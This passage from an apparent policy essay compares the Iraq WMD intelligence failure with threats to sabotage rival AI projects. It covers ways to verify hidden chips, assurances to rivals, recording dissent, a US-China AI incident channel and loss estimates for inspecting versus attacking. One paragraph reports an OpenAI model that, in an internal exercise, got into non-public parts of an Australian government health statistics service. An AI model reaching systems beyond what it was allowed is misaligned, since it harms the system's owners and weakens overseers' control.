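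The lesson matters for sabotage because the shock need not come from the rival's project. Bessent already describes a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If criminals used one of those models to shut down a power grid, officials who had long wanted to attack Chinese data centres would have an opportunity to do so, though an attack would not stop people using a model that anyone can download. Another reader pointed out that a shock can also strengthen the faction it should weaken. DeepSeek's success with few chips was arguably a reason to tighten export controls, but it probably helped those who opposed them.

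### Threatening what outsiders can observe

A government that decides to threaten sabotage anyway could avoid some of the errors of 2002 by tying the threat to activity that outsiders can observe, not to anything its rival says. This worked for Iraq's missiles, which had a range limit that inspectors could check. Outsiders could also observe Iraq's aluminium tubes, but that did not prevent the mistake over them, so the activity must also have few innocent explanations. For AI, a large number of advanced chips at an undeclared site would be a better trigger than a large number of chips alone.

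*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work of checking into separate tasks: locating computing power, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and making sure that the results of model tests are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews ways to find hidden chips and keep track of declared ones:

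| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images, including infrared | Large undeclared data centres | Somebody must still inspect the site to learn its purpose |
| Suppliers' records | Orders for the many specialised parts that a data centre needs | Suppliers must cooperate |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Whether the site holds undeclared chips | Less useful if developers spread training over many small sites |
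| Checks of building designs, a practice of the nuclear inspectors | Hidden rooms at declared data centres | No help with undeclared ones |
| Security cameras | Removal of chips, or tampering with them | The same |
| Whistleblower programmes and custody records for chips | Hidden work, even if it is spread over small sites | Depend on honest records and on somebody believing the informant |

On this evidence, AI currently resembles Iraq's nuclear programme more than its biological one. It needs big plants full of specialised equipment, and inspectors with access could probably learn a lot within months, although none of these methods would reveal a better algorithm. If developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites, AI will resemble the biological programme, which Iraq hid from capable inspectors for four years.

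Satellites are also the only method on the list that works without anyone's permission. Most of the others need governments to agree, and on 19 November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi was calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Washington can hardly expect Beijing to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres if it won't admit them to its own.

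### A way for an innocent rival to clear itself

A government making such a threat should also state how the rival can clear itself, and the test should be one that an innocent rival can pass. Iraq could not account for every weapon because it had destroyed the evidence, but it could and did destroy missiles in front of inspectors. Demanding that a developer prove it has no secret model would be like demanding that Iraq account for all its anthrax. It would be fairer to ask the developer to show how it used a particular set of chips between two dates. The developer could do this only if the chips' owner had kept good records from the start, so governments would need to agree on record-keeping before any accusation, while it still looks like routine paperwork.

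The target also has to believe the promise of relief. Pauly found that American national security strategies since 1987 have contained on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He suggests three remedies for the assurance dilemma. A coercer can separate its demands, so meeting one brings some relief even while others remain. It can restrain allies and domestic opponents who might punish the target anyway. And it can show the target what it already knows, so the target doesn't fear that a confession will reveal something new.

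Separating the weapons demands from other demands would have helped with Iraq, where Madeleine Albright rejected an end to sanctions even if Iraq met its weapons obligations. With China, the United States would have to drop a threat against automated AI research once China met the stated condition, even if the two still disagreed over trade and chips. Restraining others would be harder, because MAIM leaves every rival free to judge for itself and an American promise would not bind Russia. Sharing knowledge can expose spies, but it can also get quick results. In 1991 Iraq admitted to a nuclear weapons programme soon after inspectors had photographed its equipment. Pauly adds that targets accept some risk of punishment after they comply, so a promise can be useful even if it isn't certain.

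### Keeping doubts on the record

The agencies recorded their disagreements about Iraq, but the CIA cut them from the paper it released to the public. A rule to record dissent therefore also needs to require that any version for Congress or the public include the dissent.

Analysts should also date each piece of evidence, because old evidence can mislead. Much of the case against Iraq rested on weapons it had failed to account for in the 1990s, and this old evidence made Iraq look more dangerous than it was. In AI, old evidence will usually make a rival look weaker than it is.

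Finally, the government should say in advance what finding would lower its suspicion. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, American agencies could have written down how much their estimate should change if the inspectors found nothing in three months. When Mohamed ElBaradei then reported that he saw no sign of a nuclear programme, the agencies would have had to revise their estimate or explain why not. Before an inspection of a suspected AI site, analysts could similarly write down what equipment and records they would expect to find if their suspicions were right.

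Such a finding may not be enough by itself, since American officials also feared missing a later Iraqi attempt. But Debs and Monteiro, replying to Spaniel, wrote that a government confident of catching such attempts would not feel the need to strike on ambiguous evidence. So suspicion is more likely to stay low if the inspectors stay. Written rules restrain only governments that haven't made up their minds. If Bush had decided on war by January 2003, as several historians think, a memorandum about what would lower his suspicion would probably have made little difference.

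### The incident channel

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than inspections. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, similar to the Cold War hotlines, alongside the new dialogue. Bessent had called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

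They fear an accident that looks like an attack. American and Chinese security experts warned that month, in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A milder accident happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model, during an internal exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might well have blamed Washington.

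EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent afterwards presented their agreement that people must be involved in any major military decision as a main achievement of the trip.

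Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange arms control notices around the clock. She thinks the model is useful, but those notices concern weapons that governments own and understand, whereas private companies do the most advanced AI research. Some recent security breaches came to light only because the companies reported them. The American government cannot pass on a warning it hasn't received, so she argues the channel is pointless unless states also regulate the companies.

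The channel could help with suspicion as well as accidents. A government could use it to ask about a particular data centre before acting, or to admit privately to a limited act of sabotage so that the other side did not mistake it for the start of a war. But the answers might not be believed if the two governments had no way to check them. Saddam's government had ways to reach Washington and often told the truth after 1995, and American officials did not believe it.

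### If there is no time

Inspections, dissents and a fair hearing take months or years, and the case for acting on declared ambition is strongest if there are only days. A laboratory might hand its research over to AI and have an unbeatable lead within a month, in which case a government that insisted on those steps would lose.

This could happen, and under some assumptions attacking at once is the better choice. In the earlier invented example, a government that is 50 per cent sure of a rival's programme does no better by inspecting first than by attacking if a real programme has a 20 per cent chance of finishing before the inspectors do. If that chance is 50 per cent, the average loss is 32 from inspecting first and 20 from attacking.

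Those figures are for inspectors who start work only when the crisis begins. If they are already in place, the delay is much shorter. Suppose this cuts the chance of being too late to 2 per cent. The average loss from inspecting first is 2 + 0.5 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 20) = 12.8, well below the 20 for an attack. The less time a government expects to have, the more it needs standing inspections, agreed records and a written standard of proof before the crisis. It could also draw its red line earlier, for example at a very large training run, to get some warning before research becomes fully automatic. This would restrict more harmless work and cause more disputes.

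Standing inspections would fail if the breakthrough came from a new algorithm on a modest number of chips at a site nobody was watching. This is the hardest case, and no safeguard here would deal with it. A threat based on declarations would fail too. OpenAI, DeepSeek and others have said for years that they are trying to build AGI, so an announcement doesn't show when somebody succeeds. A developer that succeeded and feared sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet until it was too late to stop. Its rivals would still be watching the companies that had made announcements, and if they attacked one, they would probably hit the wrong laboratory.
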